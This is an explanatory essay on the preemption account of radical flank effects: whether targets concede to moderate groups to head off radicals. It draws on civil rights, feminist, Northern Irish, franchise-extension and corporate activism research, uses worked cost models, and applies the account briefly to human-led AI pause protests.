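# Do Elites Concede to Moderates to Head Off Radicals? The Preemption Account of Radical Flank Effects and AI Pause Protests

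## What is the preemption account of radical flank effects?

A radical flank effect is the effect that a social movement's radical groups have on what its moderate groups obtain. It is positive if the moderates get more than they would have without the radicals, and negative if they get less. Scholars have looked for it in civil rights and women's movements, labour history, armed and unarmed struggles against governments, and campaigns against companies.

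*The Radical Flank Revisited* (Grandy and Hiatt, 2023) recounts how the Rainforest Action Network, a confrontational environmental group, organised protests and a boycott against Staples, an office-supply chain, because it bought from companies that were clearing forest in Indonesia. Staples then decided to cooperate with the Environmental Defense Fund, a milder group that it could accept as a negotiating partner. In this example, Staples was the target, meaning the government, official or company from which a movement wants something. The Environmental Defense Fund represented the moderates, the groups whose demands or tactics the target and the public find more acceptable. The Rainforest Action Network was the radical flank, the groups whose demands or tactics the target and the public find more extreme.

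A target in that position might still make a preemptive concession, which means granting something of value to prevent an escalation it expects. According to the preemption account, positive radical flank effects arise mainly in this way.

### From Freeman to Haines

Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, trace the idea to the political scientist Jo Freeman's 1975 work on the US women's liberation movement, which described a "radical flank" whose goals differed from those of most organisations in the movement. Freeman argued that lesbian and socialist feminists pushed mainstream groups to do more than they were willing to do, and gave reform organisations such as the National Organization for Women (NOW) more bargaining power. Freeman (1978) later described that bargaining power in terms close to preemption,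 writing that women working inside institutions had succeeded only because other feminists were staging many small confrontations and might stage large ones.

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the full term "radical flank effects" in a 1984 article on the US civil rights movement. Haines expanded the argument in a 1988 book, *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, which argued that growing black radicalism had helped the mainstream organisations, against the common view that it had mostly hurt them. The evidence was largely the moderates' income from outside donors, but Haines also theorised that radicals produce crises that elites have to deal with, while moderates offer "relatively unthreatening avenues for escape" (quoted in Rowe and Carroll 2014, *Reform or Radicalism*).

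Grandy and Hiatt, citing Haines, say that organisations would prefer not to concede to moderates, but do so to head off the larger concessions they might have to make if the radicals succeeded, and to resolve crises that the radicals have already caused. The reasoning is much the same in both cases, because a company that settles in the middle of a boycott is trying to protect future sales, not recover the ones it has already lost.

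### Radical in what, and gaining what?

A group can be radical in its demands and moderate in its tactics, or the reverse. Freeman (1975) found that some feminist groups with a "reformist" label had platforms that would have changed society beyond recognition, while groups with a "radical" label mostly did educational work. Chenoweth and Schock separate a group's methods from the extent of the change it seeks, and both from its rhetoric and its willingness to compromise. Scholars usually treat violence as more radical than nonviolent direct action, direct action as more radical than conventional politics, and revolutionary aims as more radical than reformist ones.

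In the preemption account, a target makes concessions to head off what its opponents might do. A sweeping demand therefore gives a company nothing to preempt unless someone can pressure it to comply. Without that pressure, the demand may still make a smaller request look modest, but that is a contrast effect, which requires no threat.

Both labels also depend on who else is in the movement, so a group can go from radical to moderate without changing its programme. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which fought segregation mainly through courts and legislatures, once counted as radical. In *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, a review of Haines's book, Morgan (1990) describes the book's central claim as being that more radical alternatives led white Americans to support organisations they had previously thought too extreme.

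"Gain" is equally ambiguous, since it can mean money, public support, access to officials, or policy. McCammon, Bergner and Arch (2015), in *Are You One of Those Women?*, studied a policy gain, the Equal Legal Rights Amendment that organised women in Texas sought between the late 1950s and the early 1970s. They found that conflict inside the movement helped because moderates could publicly distance themselves from radicals and so appeal to political elites. Chenoweth and Schock complain that much of the earlier literature fails to separate such final outcomes from intermediate ones like funding and attention. A movement can take in more money while its chances of winning get worse. For the preemption account, the source of a gain matters as well as its size, because a sympathetic church that donates to a moderate group helps it without conceding anything.

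Haines's definition covers only the effects on moderates. In 2002, the political scientist Devashree Gupta also considered the effects on radicals, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Radicals gain | Radicals lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderates gain** | Both wings advance | The target rewards the moderates and isolates the radicals |
| **Moderates lose** | Support or influence passes from the moderates to the radicals | Repression or public anger falls on the whole movement |

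Both outcomes in the top row are positive radical flank effects in Haines's sense. A target that concedes in order to preempt usually hopes for the right-hand outcome, in which the moderates have won something and the radicals have fewer followers, but it may not get it. Rowe and Carroll argue that radicals created openings for other radicals as well as for reformers in the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle, and again in Occupy Wall Street. They object to research that treats radicals mainly as helpers of other groups.

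### The argument, step by step

Put as an argument, the preemption account runs as follows.

1. The target expects that if it refuses everyone, the radicals, or people who join them, will escalate. Escalation is a move to costlier opposition.
2. The loss that the target expects from escalation, allowing for the chance that it never happens, is greater than the cost of a concession to the moderates.
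3. Dealing with the moderates makes escalation less likely, by enough to be worth the price.
4. The target therefore gives the moderates more than it would have given them if there had been no radicals.

Escalation can mean a strike, a boycott, a blocked permit or lost votes, and need not involve violence. The target's expectation of escalation can be wrong, since a target can concede to prevent a revolt that nobody was planning. But the expectation must be about the radicals. If the target had expected the same trouble from the moderates alone, it would have made the same offer without a radical flank.

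The claim that conceding to moderates makes escalation less likely looks like the weakest part of the account, because the concession goes to one group and the threat comes from another. The radicals may not stop. But they need recruits, tolerance and an audience, and a concession can satisfy enough of the people who supply these to leave the radicals isolated. A concession can also backfire if everyone can see that it followed a threat, because people may conclude that threats work.

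*Harmony in Discord* (Rooney 2024), a bachelor's thesis that applies Gupta's work to the civil rights movement, draws from it five conditions that affect these steps. The movement must have split, and outsiders must recognise the split, or the target has no separate group of moderates to reward. Whether the effect is then positive or negative depends on how clearly the moderates set themselves apart, how vulnerable the target is, and how much it would lose by conceding. Gupta assumes that targets avoid concessions of any kind when they can. A government has more reason to bargain when it is too weak to suppress the movement, or would lose too much by doing so, than when it is confident of controlling the situation by force.

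Freeman (1978) describes such bargaining in unusual detail at the 1976 Democratic convention. Feminist delegates wanted a rule requiring women to make up half of every delegation from 1980, and they had enough votes on the rules committee to force a floor fight. Jimmy Carter, the presumptive nominee, wanted to avoid a public quarrel that would spoil the party's unusual harmony, so his aides worked out compromise language with a group of women beforehand. Carter rejected that text, and a small meeting produced another the next day. Throughout, the National Women's Political Caucus knew from its own poll of the delegations that the rule would lose a floor vote. The threat still gave the delegates leverage, because a floor fight would have damaged the show of unity even if Carter had won it. The women's caucus accepted the compromise and voted at the same meeting to bring the demand back if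 the party had not reached equal numbers by 1978.

At the Republican convention that summer, feminists had an inside group but no outside one, because NOW had left when asked to. The inside group sought only to keep the Equal Rights Amendment in the platform, which President Ford's campaign already supported. Freeman attributes much of the difference between the conventions to outside pressure, but acknowledges that the two parties were very different places to work in. Comparing two conventions cannot separate the effect of outside pressure from that of party differences. The comparison still illustrates how the preemption account applies when the feared escalation is only an embarrassing debate.

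The main implication of the preemption account is that preemption produces a radical flank effect only when radicals pose a credible threat, meaning a prospect of escalation that the target believes is likely enough and harmful enough to act on. A target that expects no escalation has nothing to preempt, and one that could easily absorb the escalation is better off refusing to concede. But a target that takes a threat seriously may call the police rather than concede to the moderates. Moderates may also benefit from radicals who frighten nobody, so a positive effect is not by itself evidence that the target was afraid.

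### Wins that are not preemption

Victories that a movement wins through its own disruption are easily mistaken for radical flank effects. When a union strikes until the employer raises wages, the same group causes the disruption and receives the concession. Large unarmed campaigns against governments can work in a similar way. The civil resistance research that Chenoweth and Schock summarise attributes their power to mass participation and noncooperation, which cut a government off from the people and institutions it depends on. Such campaigns may be good evidence that targets yield to pressure, but they don't show that a more extreme group helped a milder one. The 1976 convention is a borderline case because the coalition that could force the floor fight was also negotiating the settlement. Only the outside pressure from NOW makes it resemble a flank effect.

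Persuasion is harder to distinguish from preemption, because a persuaded target and a frightened one may sign the same agreement. A target that concedes preemptively still dislikes the demand but would rather meet it than face a fight. If the threat disappeared, it would have reason to stop conceding or let the agreement lapse, whereas a target that had come to agree with the demand would carry on. Radicals can also persuade people inside the movement. Freeman describes how ideas that began in small radical feminist groups later became NOW resolutions, including a 1973 commitment to support civil rights laws against discrimination based on sexual orientation. This changed what the moderates asked for, but it doesn't show whether a legislature then gave them more of it, or did so out of fear.

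When moderates do gain because of radicals, preemption is only one possible explanation. Radicals may instead make moderates seem more reasonable, draw attention to a neglected issue, prompt outsiders to fund the milder groups, spread a culture of protest that moderates adopt, or protect moderates from violence.

The best strategy for groups that seek a pause in AI development depends on which explanation is right. A pause protest is a public demonstration demanding a halt to, or moratorium on, the development of more powerful AI. These groups are a radical flank because their demand goes well beyond the safety testing and disclosure rules that more moderate advocates ask for, though their tactics are hardly radical when the protest is a small, peaceful gathering outside an office. On the preemption account, such a protest helps the moderates only if a company or government thinks it could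 grow into something damaging, such as a loss of votes or employees. An organiser who believes that account should work on being able to cause such losses. One who thinks that contrast or attention explains the effect should care more about how the demand sounds to the public. Moderates also have to judge which explanation is right when they decide whether to denounce the pause groups or quietly welcome them.

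## When is conceding to moderates cheaper than refusing?

A target that faces a divided movement has four options. It can refuse everyone, repress the movement, give the radicals what they want, or give the moderates something smaller. If it chooses the option it expects to harm it least, the moderates gain only when it expects each of the other three to do it more harm than a deal with them.

Let L be the loss that the target would suffer from escalation, and p the chance of escalation if it refuses. Refusing then has an expected cost of p × L, so a 40% chance of losing $100 million counts as a cost of $40 million. If the target concedes to the moderates, it pays the concession cost, C, for certain. The chance of escalation changes to q, which will seldom be zero, and the expected total is C + q × L. Conceding is cheaper than refusing when that total is less than p × L, or, rearranged, when

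(p − q) × L > C

The left side is the expected loss that the concession prevents, and the right side is what the target gives up by making it. All of these quantities are the target's own estimates.

Repression also takes up police time, brings lawsuits and bad publicity, and leaves some risk of escalation. Giving in to the radicals leaves some risk of escalation too, and it hurts elites more than repression does.

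### Three worked cases

The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars. In every case, conceding to the moderates costs 15, cracking down costs 10 and conceding fully to the radicals costs 60.

| | Serious threat, moderates can calm it | Escalation very unlikely | Huge threat, moderates restrain nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from escalation (L) | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Chance of escalation after refusing (p) | 40% | 1% | 40% |
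| Chance after conceding to moderates (q) | 10% | 0% | 40% |
| Chance after a crackdown | 25% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Chance after conceding to radicals | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| **Expected cost of refusing** | 40 | **1** | 400 |
| **Expected cost of repressing** | 35 | 10.5 | 260 |
| **Expected cost of conceding to radicals** | 65 | 60 | **110** |
| **Expected cost of conceding to moderates** | **25** | 15 | 415 |

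When the moderates can calm a serious threat, the target gives up 15 to prevent an expected loss of 30. The moderates could have asked for more, but only up to 25, because above that the target would do better to crack down. If the police could cut the risk remaining after a crackdown to 10%, the target would lose only 20 in total by repressing, and the moderates would get nothing, even though the threat and their ability to calm it were unchanged. Real crackdowns can also raise the risk, which would make the moderates' offer more attractive.

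When escalation is very unlikely, a concession that removed the risk completely would save the target only 1. The target might still agree to something that costs less than 1, such as a meeting or a sympathetic statement. A 1% chance of escalation could justify the full concession if the possible loss were above 1,500. A small p therefore doesn't rule out preemption by itself, but the feared loss has to be enormous or the concession trivial.

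When the threat is huge, the loss at stake is ten times that in the first column, but the moderates still get nothing, because the target would give them 15 and face the same 40% risk as before. If the radicals would keep a bargain, the target does better to deal with them directly.

The size of the threat therefore limits what moderates can obtain, since no concession can prevent more than the whole expected loss. How close they get to that limit depends on how much they can reduce the risk. Suppose L is 100 and C is 15. If moderates can eliminate a 20% risk, conceding is worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of 20. If they can only reduce a 90% risk to 80%, conceding is not worthwhile because it prevents an expected loss of only 10.

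Moderates can reduce the risk without controlling the radicals, by calling off their own protests or winning over potential recruits. Northern Ireland in 1968 shows how this can fall short. On 5 October, police charged civil rights marchers in Derry with batons while Irish television filmed them, and pressure on the unionist government rose sharply. On 22 November the prime minister, Terence O'Neill, announced a Five-Point Plan that dealt with housing and complaints against officials but did not give every adult a vote in local elections. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, recount that the moderate Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association responded with a truce, while People's Democracy, a student group formed that October, planned another march. The moderates could not hold the students to their truce. The government's chief whip had warned the cabinet that the agitation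 would continue if the package left out the franchise.

### Luders's four types of target

The political scientist Joseph Luders developed a similar account of costs in a 2006 article on how southern businesses responded to the US civil rights movement, and extended it in a 2010 book. Disruption costs, as Turner and De Fazio summarise them, are the losses a movement causes its target, and concession costs are the "actual or anticipated losses resulting from acceding to movement demands". In the notation above, the disruption cost is roughly p × L and the concession cost is C. Each can be high or low, which gives four types of target.

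Luders expects *accommodators*, which face high disruption costs and low concession costs, to give way. Nashville's downtown stores came to fit this description in 1960, when black college students across the South were sitting down at lunch counters that served only white customers. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews 2015) describes how six Nashville stores desegregated their counters on the same day, on a trial basis and without advance press coverage. The sit-ins had made refusal expensive, and by acting together and quietly, the stores made it harder for angry white customers to punish any one of them.

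*Vacillators* stand to lose a lot whether they concede or refuse, so they swing between token concessions, negotiation and repression. In Austin, the managers of Woolworth's and Kress, two national chains, would not desegregate unless locally owned stores did too, because they feared being singled out as "Yankee Merchants". Chains were especially visible targets for protesters, but a chain that desegregated alone risked a local backlash. The Austin chains were in much the same business as the Nashville stores but had no agreement with their competitors. A target can evidently change type even when the protesters do nothing differently.

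*Resisters* have little to fear from disruption and a lot to lose by conceding. A restaurant that had only ever served white customers was close to this type, because it had no black trade to lose in a boycott. Department and dime stores did have black trade to lose, since they invited black customers to shop but refused to seat them at the lunch counter. By May 1963, according to Justice Department figures that Biggs and Andrews cite, 204 cities had at least one desegregated lunch counter, but only 141 had a desegregated restaurant.

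*Conformers* have little at stake either way and follow local custom. Luders counts manufacturing among the sectors that protest could not easily hurt, and a factory that sold its goods elsewhere had no strong reason to care whether downtown lunch counters were segregated. Such a business supports segregation while it is the custom and drops it when the custom changes. That makes some apparent concessions hard to interpret, because a business that desegregates to follow a new custom is not preempting protest. Lunch counters in Orlando and Fredericksburg desegregated after minimal local protest, when nearby cities had seen more. Biggs and Andrews suggest that businesses in such places may have been preempting protest or adapting to a new norm.

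Third parties can also change the costs of conceding or refusing. In *Local Struggles*, a chapter of the 2010 book, Luders describes targets as estimating these costs partly from what they expect others to do. In Albany, Georgia, businesses tried to concede, but the city commission stopped them.

Targets can also be wrong about what conceding will cost. Wright's *Southern Business and Public Accommodations* finds that desegregation was extremely good for southern business, although downtown business communities had believed that segregation was the profitable policy. If the merchants had known this, many would have conceded without a threat. Instead, protest had to outweigh an imagined loss, which it could do without changing anyone's mind about segregation itself. The Birmingham property magnate Sidney Smyer led the local elite's push for integration during the 1963 boycott, yet declared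 that May, "I'm still a segregationist", according to ArcaMax's *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons*.

Luders's scheme covers how badly a movement can hurt a target and how much its demands would cost, but it has no counterpart to q, which covers whether a deal with one wing would quiet the other. Adding q suggests looking for preemption among vacillators, since accommodators will probably settle with any group and resisters with none. A vacillator would lose heavily by either holding out or giving in fully, so a moderate group that asks for less has the most to offer it.

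Turner and De Fazio raise a different difficulty. They find that most of O'Neill's cabinet behaved as vacillators, caught between London, which threatened to cut off money and impose the vote, and loyalist supporters who might turn on them. But William Craig, the minister of home affairs, resisted throughout under the same pressures and lost his job. They conclude that ideology and emotion belong in the calculation. One could count Craig's convictions as a very high concession cost, but a theory that allows this after the event can explain any refusal. They also admit that Craig's stance may have been more calculated than it looks, since he later led hardline loyalists outside the government.

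### Why a promise may not be enough

So far we have assumed that the target delivers a concession all at once. But many concessions are promises to do something later, which reduce the risk of escalation only if people expect the target to keep them once the danger has passed. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) builds a model around this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them.

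In the model, a rich minority holds power over a poor majority. The poor can revolt only in some periods, and neither side controls which. A revolution always succeeds and takes everything from the rich, but it also destroys part of the economy. When the poor can revolt, the rich can try to buy them off with a tax-funded transfer, or they can extend the franchise, which lets the poor set the tax rate permanently. When the poor can't revolt, the rich have no reason to make transfers, and both sides know this.

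Suppose a poor household earns 10 a year, and the largest transfer the rich can make would add 5. The household would have 12 a year permanently after a revolution and 15 in a democracy. If it values each year at 90% of the year before, revolution is worth 120 in total and democracy 150. Now suppose the poor can revolt this year, and the rich offer to pay the full transfer but keep power. The household knows that in future the rich will pay only in years when revolt is possible. If revolt is possible in half of all years, the offer is worth 127.5 and the household accepts. If revolt is possible in one year in fifty, the offer is worth 105.9, of which 100 is the household's own earnings, and the household prefers revolution. The rich can then prevent a revolution only by accepting democracy, which takes away their power to stop paying.

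This leads to a result that Acemoglu and Robinson call perhaps paradoxical. If a well-organised opposition can threaten the elite often, it may get benefits instead of power, because the elite will have to keep providing them. If the threat is rare, the elite has to make a lasting transfer of power, because nobody would believe a promise of later benefits. They suggest that this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state without extending the franchise, while Britain and France extended it. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2018) corrects the formal proposition that marks the boundary between the two responses, but the point about believable promises does not depend on exactly where that boundary lies.

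Some statistical evidence supports the idea that fear of revolution drove these reforms. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of European countries from 1820 to 1938, uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries as a proxy for the threat at home and finds strong support for the theory. But Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* acknowledges that large demonstrations have sometimes produced no obvious reform.

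This is not yet a theory of radical flanks, because the poor in the model act as one group. The people who receive the concession are the people who made the threat, so there are no separate moderates to reward. The most obvious way to introduce moderates is to give the vote to only some of the poor, but in the model this has no commitment value unless the poor become a majority of voters, because the rich could still outvote them and end the transfers. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 was a similar partial extension, which gave the vote to the middle classes and left most people without it. Acemoglu and Robinson say that a version of the model with a middle class could handle gradual extensions, but the version they solve does not.

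The commitment argument still matters for what moderates should ask for. If the radicals are a threat now but may not be next year, a pledge of future cooperation will do little to calm their supporters, because the target can drop it once the threat fades. A statute or a permanent seat on a decision-making body is harder to take back, so it should lower the risk of escalation more, though the target will also see it as a larger concession.

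### Does paying invite further demands?

A target may refuse even a small concession because it expects the next group to ask for more. If D is the expected harm to the target from later demands that the concession encourages, conceding beats refusing only when (p − q) × L exceeds C + D. In the first worked case, conceding to moderates left the target 10 better off than a crackdown and 15 better off than refusing. If D is above 10 and repression encourages no new demands, the target will repress.

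The worry that one concession will lead to others has some basis. Biggs and Andrews studied 334 southern cities and found that a sit-in in early 1960 made the odds of a city desegregating lunch counters by the end of the year about five times higher, after allowing for differences in local organisation, politics and the economy. Over time, desegregation in one city also made it more likely in nearby cities, so a merchant who gave way made it harder for merchants there to refuse. They also cite research finding that Wal-Mart was more likely to open a proposed store despite protests if the site was isolated, where a local dispute had little chance of spreading.

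Conceding to moderates partly answers the objection, because the target can appear to reward negotiation rather than disruption. If only the group that negotiates gets an agreement, other groups have some reason to negotiate. A smaller demand also makes it easier to describe the agreement as a final settlement.

The answer fails when everyone can see that the moderates made no progress until the radicals appeared. It also fails when the moderates themselves treat the settlement as a first step, as the women's caucus did at the 1976 Democratic convention. British electoral reform went much further than its first sponsors wanted. Earl Grey, who introduced the 1831 bill as prime minister, told Parliament that nobody was more opposed to universal suffrage than he was, and that he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". The Chartists, a mass movement for wider voting rights, followed in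 the 1830s and 1840s, and further Reform Acts came in 1867 and 1884.

That sequence doesn't prove that the first concession caused the later ones. Lord John Russell tried several times in the 1850s to extend the vote to better-off workers, but the House of Commons was largely hostile because it saw no need. It extended the vote in 1867, after an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of the previous summer. On Acemoglu and Robinson's reading, a renewed threat produced each reform, and Grey's concession in 1832 had delayed the next one by 35 years. An opponent of concessions could reply that the 1832 act had made the next demand easier to imagine, though both accounts could be true.

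A concession that gives moderates lasting power is more believable, but it also puts them in a better position to ask for more. In the franchise model, this power is why granting the vote works, as the poor stop threatening revolution once they can get what they want by voting. A target that wants a concession with no further consequences will tend to offer something temporary, which may not calm anyone.

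### Rewarding radicals without admitting it

Officials and executives also dislike being seen to give in, so the humiliation of conceding is one reason for them to refuse. Most ministers in O'Neill's cabinet thought it unwise to make radical changes to the law under what they called "duress", even while London was pressing them to do so.

Moderates can reduce that part of the cost by giving the target someone respectable to settle with. In the southern cities that Biggs and Andrews describe, students carried out the sit-ins, but established leaders from the NAACP and civic and ministerial associations were central to the negotiations. In most cities, the students and the more militant adults took no direct part in the talks. White business leaders could tell themselves and their customers that they had reached an understanding with people they already knew. A company that settles with a cooperative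 environmental group while a hostile one pickets its stores gets similar cover.

Conceding to moderates works only if the target's own supporters can tell them apart from the radicals. Craig repeatedly claimed that the Northern Irish civil rights movement was a front for the Irish Republican Army (IRA), the armed group fighting to end British rule, and a senior police officer reported that the marchers' opponents did not distinguish between the two. Those opponents saw any reform for the moderates as a surrender to the IRA, so dealing with the moderates was no easier politically than dealing with the radicals.

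Conceding quietly also has a drawback, because a concession calms potential radicals only if they hear about it and think it matters. The Nashville stores did not need publicity because any black customer who sat down at the counter would discover the change. But a private assurance to a few moderate leaders gives the radicals' supporters no reason to stay at home. If the target announces the assurance to reach those supporters, it also tells everyone else that the pressure worked.

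## Why would a company deal with a cooperative group to avoid a hostile one?

When activists threaten a company, its competitors are usually in the same position, and a moderate group may have time to work with only one company. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) models companies competing for such a partner. Unlike Acemoglu and Robinson's franchise model, this model has separate players for radicals and moderates.

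The moderates here are a cooperative activist, and the radical flank is a confrontational one. Companies seem to recognise the difference. In a 2014 survey by the trade publication GreenBiz, businesses' ratings of environmental groups put the Environmental Defense Fund among the "Trusted Partners" and the Rainforest Action Network among "The Uninvited".

### How two firms bid for protection

In the model, two firms profit from a practice that both activists want to change. Each firm offers the cooperative activist a change in its practices, measured by the profit it would give up. The cooperative activist chooses one firm, which carries out its offer and receives a reward, r, such as an endorsement that attracts customers. The confrontational activist leaves that firm alone and campaigns against the other, which gives in and makes changes that cost it h, the harm the campaign would otherwise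 have done.

A firm that offers x and wins the partnership ends up with r − x, while a firm that loses gets −h. Winning is therefore better whenever x is below r + h. If one firm offers less than that, the other can offer slightly more, win, and still be better off than if it lost. The bidding stops when both firms offer r + h. A firm that then raised its offer would win but end up worse off than if it faced the campaign, and a firm that lowered its offer would lose and face the campaign, so neither gains by changing its offer.

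Suppose the endorsement is worth 20.

| Harm threatened (h) | Each firm's offer (r + h) | Result for the partner | Result for the other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 21 | −1 | −1 |
| 30 | 50 | −30 | −30 |
| 52 | 72 | −52 | −52 |

When the threat h from radicals is 30, the cooperative activist gets a concession of 50 without threatening anyone. It would have got 20 without the radicals, so the radical flank effect is 30. When h is close to zero, firms still bid for the activist's endorsement because it is valuable to them, but the radicals add almost nothing to the concession. A partnership between a company and a moderate group is therefore weak evidence that the company feared radicals.

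The partner ends up no better off than the firm it outbid, because competition pushes its offer to the cooperative activist up to the full value of the protection. This depends on the activist taking only one partner and on the firms bidding against each other. If the firms agreed to offer nothing, one would gain 20 from a free endorsement and the other would lose 30, for a combined loss of 10 instead of 60.

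Real firms rarely know whether an activist prefers one of them. Baron, Neale and Rao add this uncertainty, which lowers the offers because a firm wastes money if it bids high for an activist who would have chosen it anyway. If the threat is 30 and the activist could prefer either firm by up to 6, with every value in that range equally likely, each firm offers 44 instead of 50.

The threats can also differ. Calling the firms A and T, firm A's offer is

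r + ⅔h_A + ⅓h_T − (an allowance for favouritism)

If the harm facing firm T rises by 3, T raises its offer by 2 and A raises its offer by 1. The threat to A hasn't changed, but A has to compete with a rival that now wants the partnership more.

A company offers the cooperative activist more when the hostile one poses a greater threat, so the cooperative activist has a reason to help pay for the hostile campaign. In the model, it pays half the cost if it cares about their combined results, and less than half if it cares only about its own. Donors could also fund the hostile campaign for this reason, without any contact between the groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 to the Environmental Defense Fund, though grants to both don't show that the foundation wanted one to strengthen the other.

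### The online experiment

Baron, Neale and Rao then had people play the roles online, in a story about internet privacy. Adcom and Tracker were firms that could each earn $100 by identifying internet users for advertisers. Adcom had a basic privacy policy, which had cost it $10, and Tracker had none. PrivacyPlus, the cooperative activist, would give one firm an endorsement worth $20. Stryker, the confrontational activist, would drive advertisers away from the other. Stryker had $10 to spend, enough to do $30 of harm. PrivacyPlus could raise the harm to $45 by contributing $10, or to $52 by contributing $20.

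The researchers recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and obtained 837 usable responses. In one treatment, PrivacyPlus decided how much to contribute, and in another, Stryker decided how much to request. In a third, Stryker could spend different amounts against each firm. The researchers recorded participants' choices and later combined randomly drawn participants in 120,000 simulated plays of each treatment, rather than having them play against each other.

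The simple model predicts offers of $50, $65 and $72 for harms of $30, $45 and $52. Average offers rose with the harm but were $8 to $14 lower than predicted, which fits the idea that firms were unsure whom PrivacyPlus favoured. When Stryker could treat the firms differently, it did less harm to Adcom. Leaving out participants who spent nothing, the average harm was about $36 for Adcom and $44 for Tracker, and the firms offered about $45 and $53. Although Adcom offered less, PrivacyPlus chose it in more than 60% of those plays. Both activists seem to have favoured Adcom because it had a privacy policy, even though the policy did not affect the payoffs in the game.

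Many participants also saw that the moderates gained from the threat. About two-thirds of those playing PrivacyPlus gave money to Stryker's campaign, although the instructions did not mention that a stronger campaign would lead to better offers.

Participants in the PrivacyPlus role rated how extreme both groups' tactics were, but their ratings did not significantly predict how much they gave Stryker or which firm they chose. In the third treatment, however, Stryker players spent more against Tracker if they thought PrivacyPlus was moderate. Baron, Neale and Rao conclude that payoffs drove behaviour more than perceptions did. This supports preemption over contrast effects only weakly, because the game gave contrast effects little chance to occur. Participants earned money according to the payoffs, and the firms had no customers or voters to impress.

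### What the experiment leaves open

Baron, Neale and Rao say that the experiment calibrates behaviour and does not test the theory. It was meant to measure whether activists have favourites, whether they notice that threats help moderates, and whose achievements they care about, since the theory's predictions depend on the answers.

The rise in offers is also less informative than it looks. Participants playing firms saw the three levels of harm in ascending order, each with a table of payoffs. The researchers excluded anyone who lowered an offer when the harm went up, because that participant had probably misunderstood the game. As a result, the remaining offers could only stay level or rise.

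Participants playing a firm always faced a threat of at least $30 in harm, so the experiment can't show how people would respond to a radical group that seemed almost harmless. Where the simulation needed offers for zero harm, the researchers estimated them at about $9.

The assumption that the targeted firm gives in may matter most. PrivacyPlus participants read that a targeted company's best action was to adopt privacy protections equal to the harm. A real company could ignore the campaign, fight it or wait for the activists to run out of money. The formula can account for these possibilities if h is the expected loss, as in the general cost inequality. A campaign with a one in ten chance of causing a loss of 50 would add only 5 to the moderates' concession.

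In the model, the partnership also protects the winner completely. If it prevented only half of a harm of 30, the most a firm should offer would fall from 50 to 35. When Staples resumed buying from Asia Pulp and Paper, a supplier that critics had accused of deforestation, it agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the supplier's forest pledge. The Rainforest Action Network still criticised Staples and protested at its stores. Protection may also cover only one issue. Wal-Mart's work with the Environmental Defense Fund may have persuaded some environmentalists to back off, but union-backed groups kept campaigning against its labour policies.

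### Why firms act before a campaign starts

Some companies change their practices before any activist has approached them. In *Self-Regulation and the Market for Activism*, Baron (2016) explains this by noting that activists have many more possible targets than they can campaign against, and that a firm must act before it knows whether they will choose it. To be safe, it must change its practices enough that an activist who did choose it would decide not to campaign.

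Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of being targeted by a campaign that would cost it 50, so its expected loss is 5. If changes costing 4 would satisfy an activist, the firm should make them now. If those changes would cost 8, the firm is better off taking the risk, perhaps while making some smaller changes that leave a campaign less likely to succeed. When many firms make this calculation, a few activists can affect companies they will never contact.

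Baron expects activists to prefer vulnerable firms, which therefore have to do more to deter them. Some of those firms will risk a campaign instead, and firms that a campaign could hardly hurt will ignore activists altogether. Radical activists can threaten firms that are too resilient for moderates to threaten, but they also cost more to satisfy. The theory also implies that a stronger threat leads to fewer campaigns, because more firms act in advance. Counting boycotts could therefore understate activism's influence, especially on the companies that take it most seriously.

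Firms can also act together. After the Rainforest Action Network campaigned against Citigroup over loans for infrastructure projects that threatened ecosystems and indigenous peoples, Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles, a set of standards for such lending. A decade later, 80 banks in 34 countries applied them, probably far more than activists could have campaigned against, though some may have joined because the standards had become normal in the industry.

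All this depends on the activist stopping once the firm has done enough. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2007) models a campaign as a demand backed by a promised reward and a threat of harm. In the model, better existing practices lead to higher demands. A firm that spends 4 to avoid a campaign may therefore be asked for more, and a firm that expects this has no reason to spend the 4.

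Baron and Diermeier describe two ways around this problem. An activist who deals with many firms over many years has a reputation to protect, so firms may believe its promise to stop. A firm may also not need a promise if its changes lead the activist to target a competitor instead. It then only has to be a slightly less attractive target than the next firm, which gives the next firm a reason to improve too. Competition between firms can therefore raise standards even if they don't trust the activists.

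If radicals can make a believable promise to leave a company alone, the company may not need the moderates. *Radical activism and self-regulation*, a theoretical study of nonviolent civil disobedience, concludes that activists should guarantee to leave firms alone in exchange for concessions, and save disruption for the most polluting and least vulnerable firms. Moderates are more useful as partners when a company distrusts the radicals or finds a deal with them unacceptable, but in that case the moderates also have more difficulty guaranteeing that the radicals will stay away.

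### Keeping the government out

Companies may worry less about a campaign than about the law it could lead to. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms can prevent regulation through voluntary restraint, because citizens have to bear the cost of organising for it. For example, if strict rules would be worth 25 to citizens and organising would cost 10, organising is worthwhile. If firms voluntarily provide improvements worth 16, the rules would add only 9, so organising is no longer worthwhile and the firms avoid regulation by giving up less than the law would have required.

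Maxwell and colleagues also find that firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when membership in conservation groups grew. They treat growing membership as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, but it might equally mean that customers and employees cared more about pollution. Even if firms acted out of fear of regulation, the pressure came from the movement in general, not from its radicals in particular.

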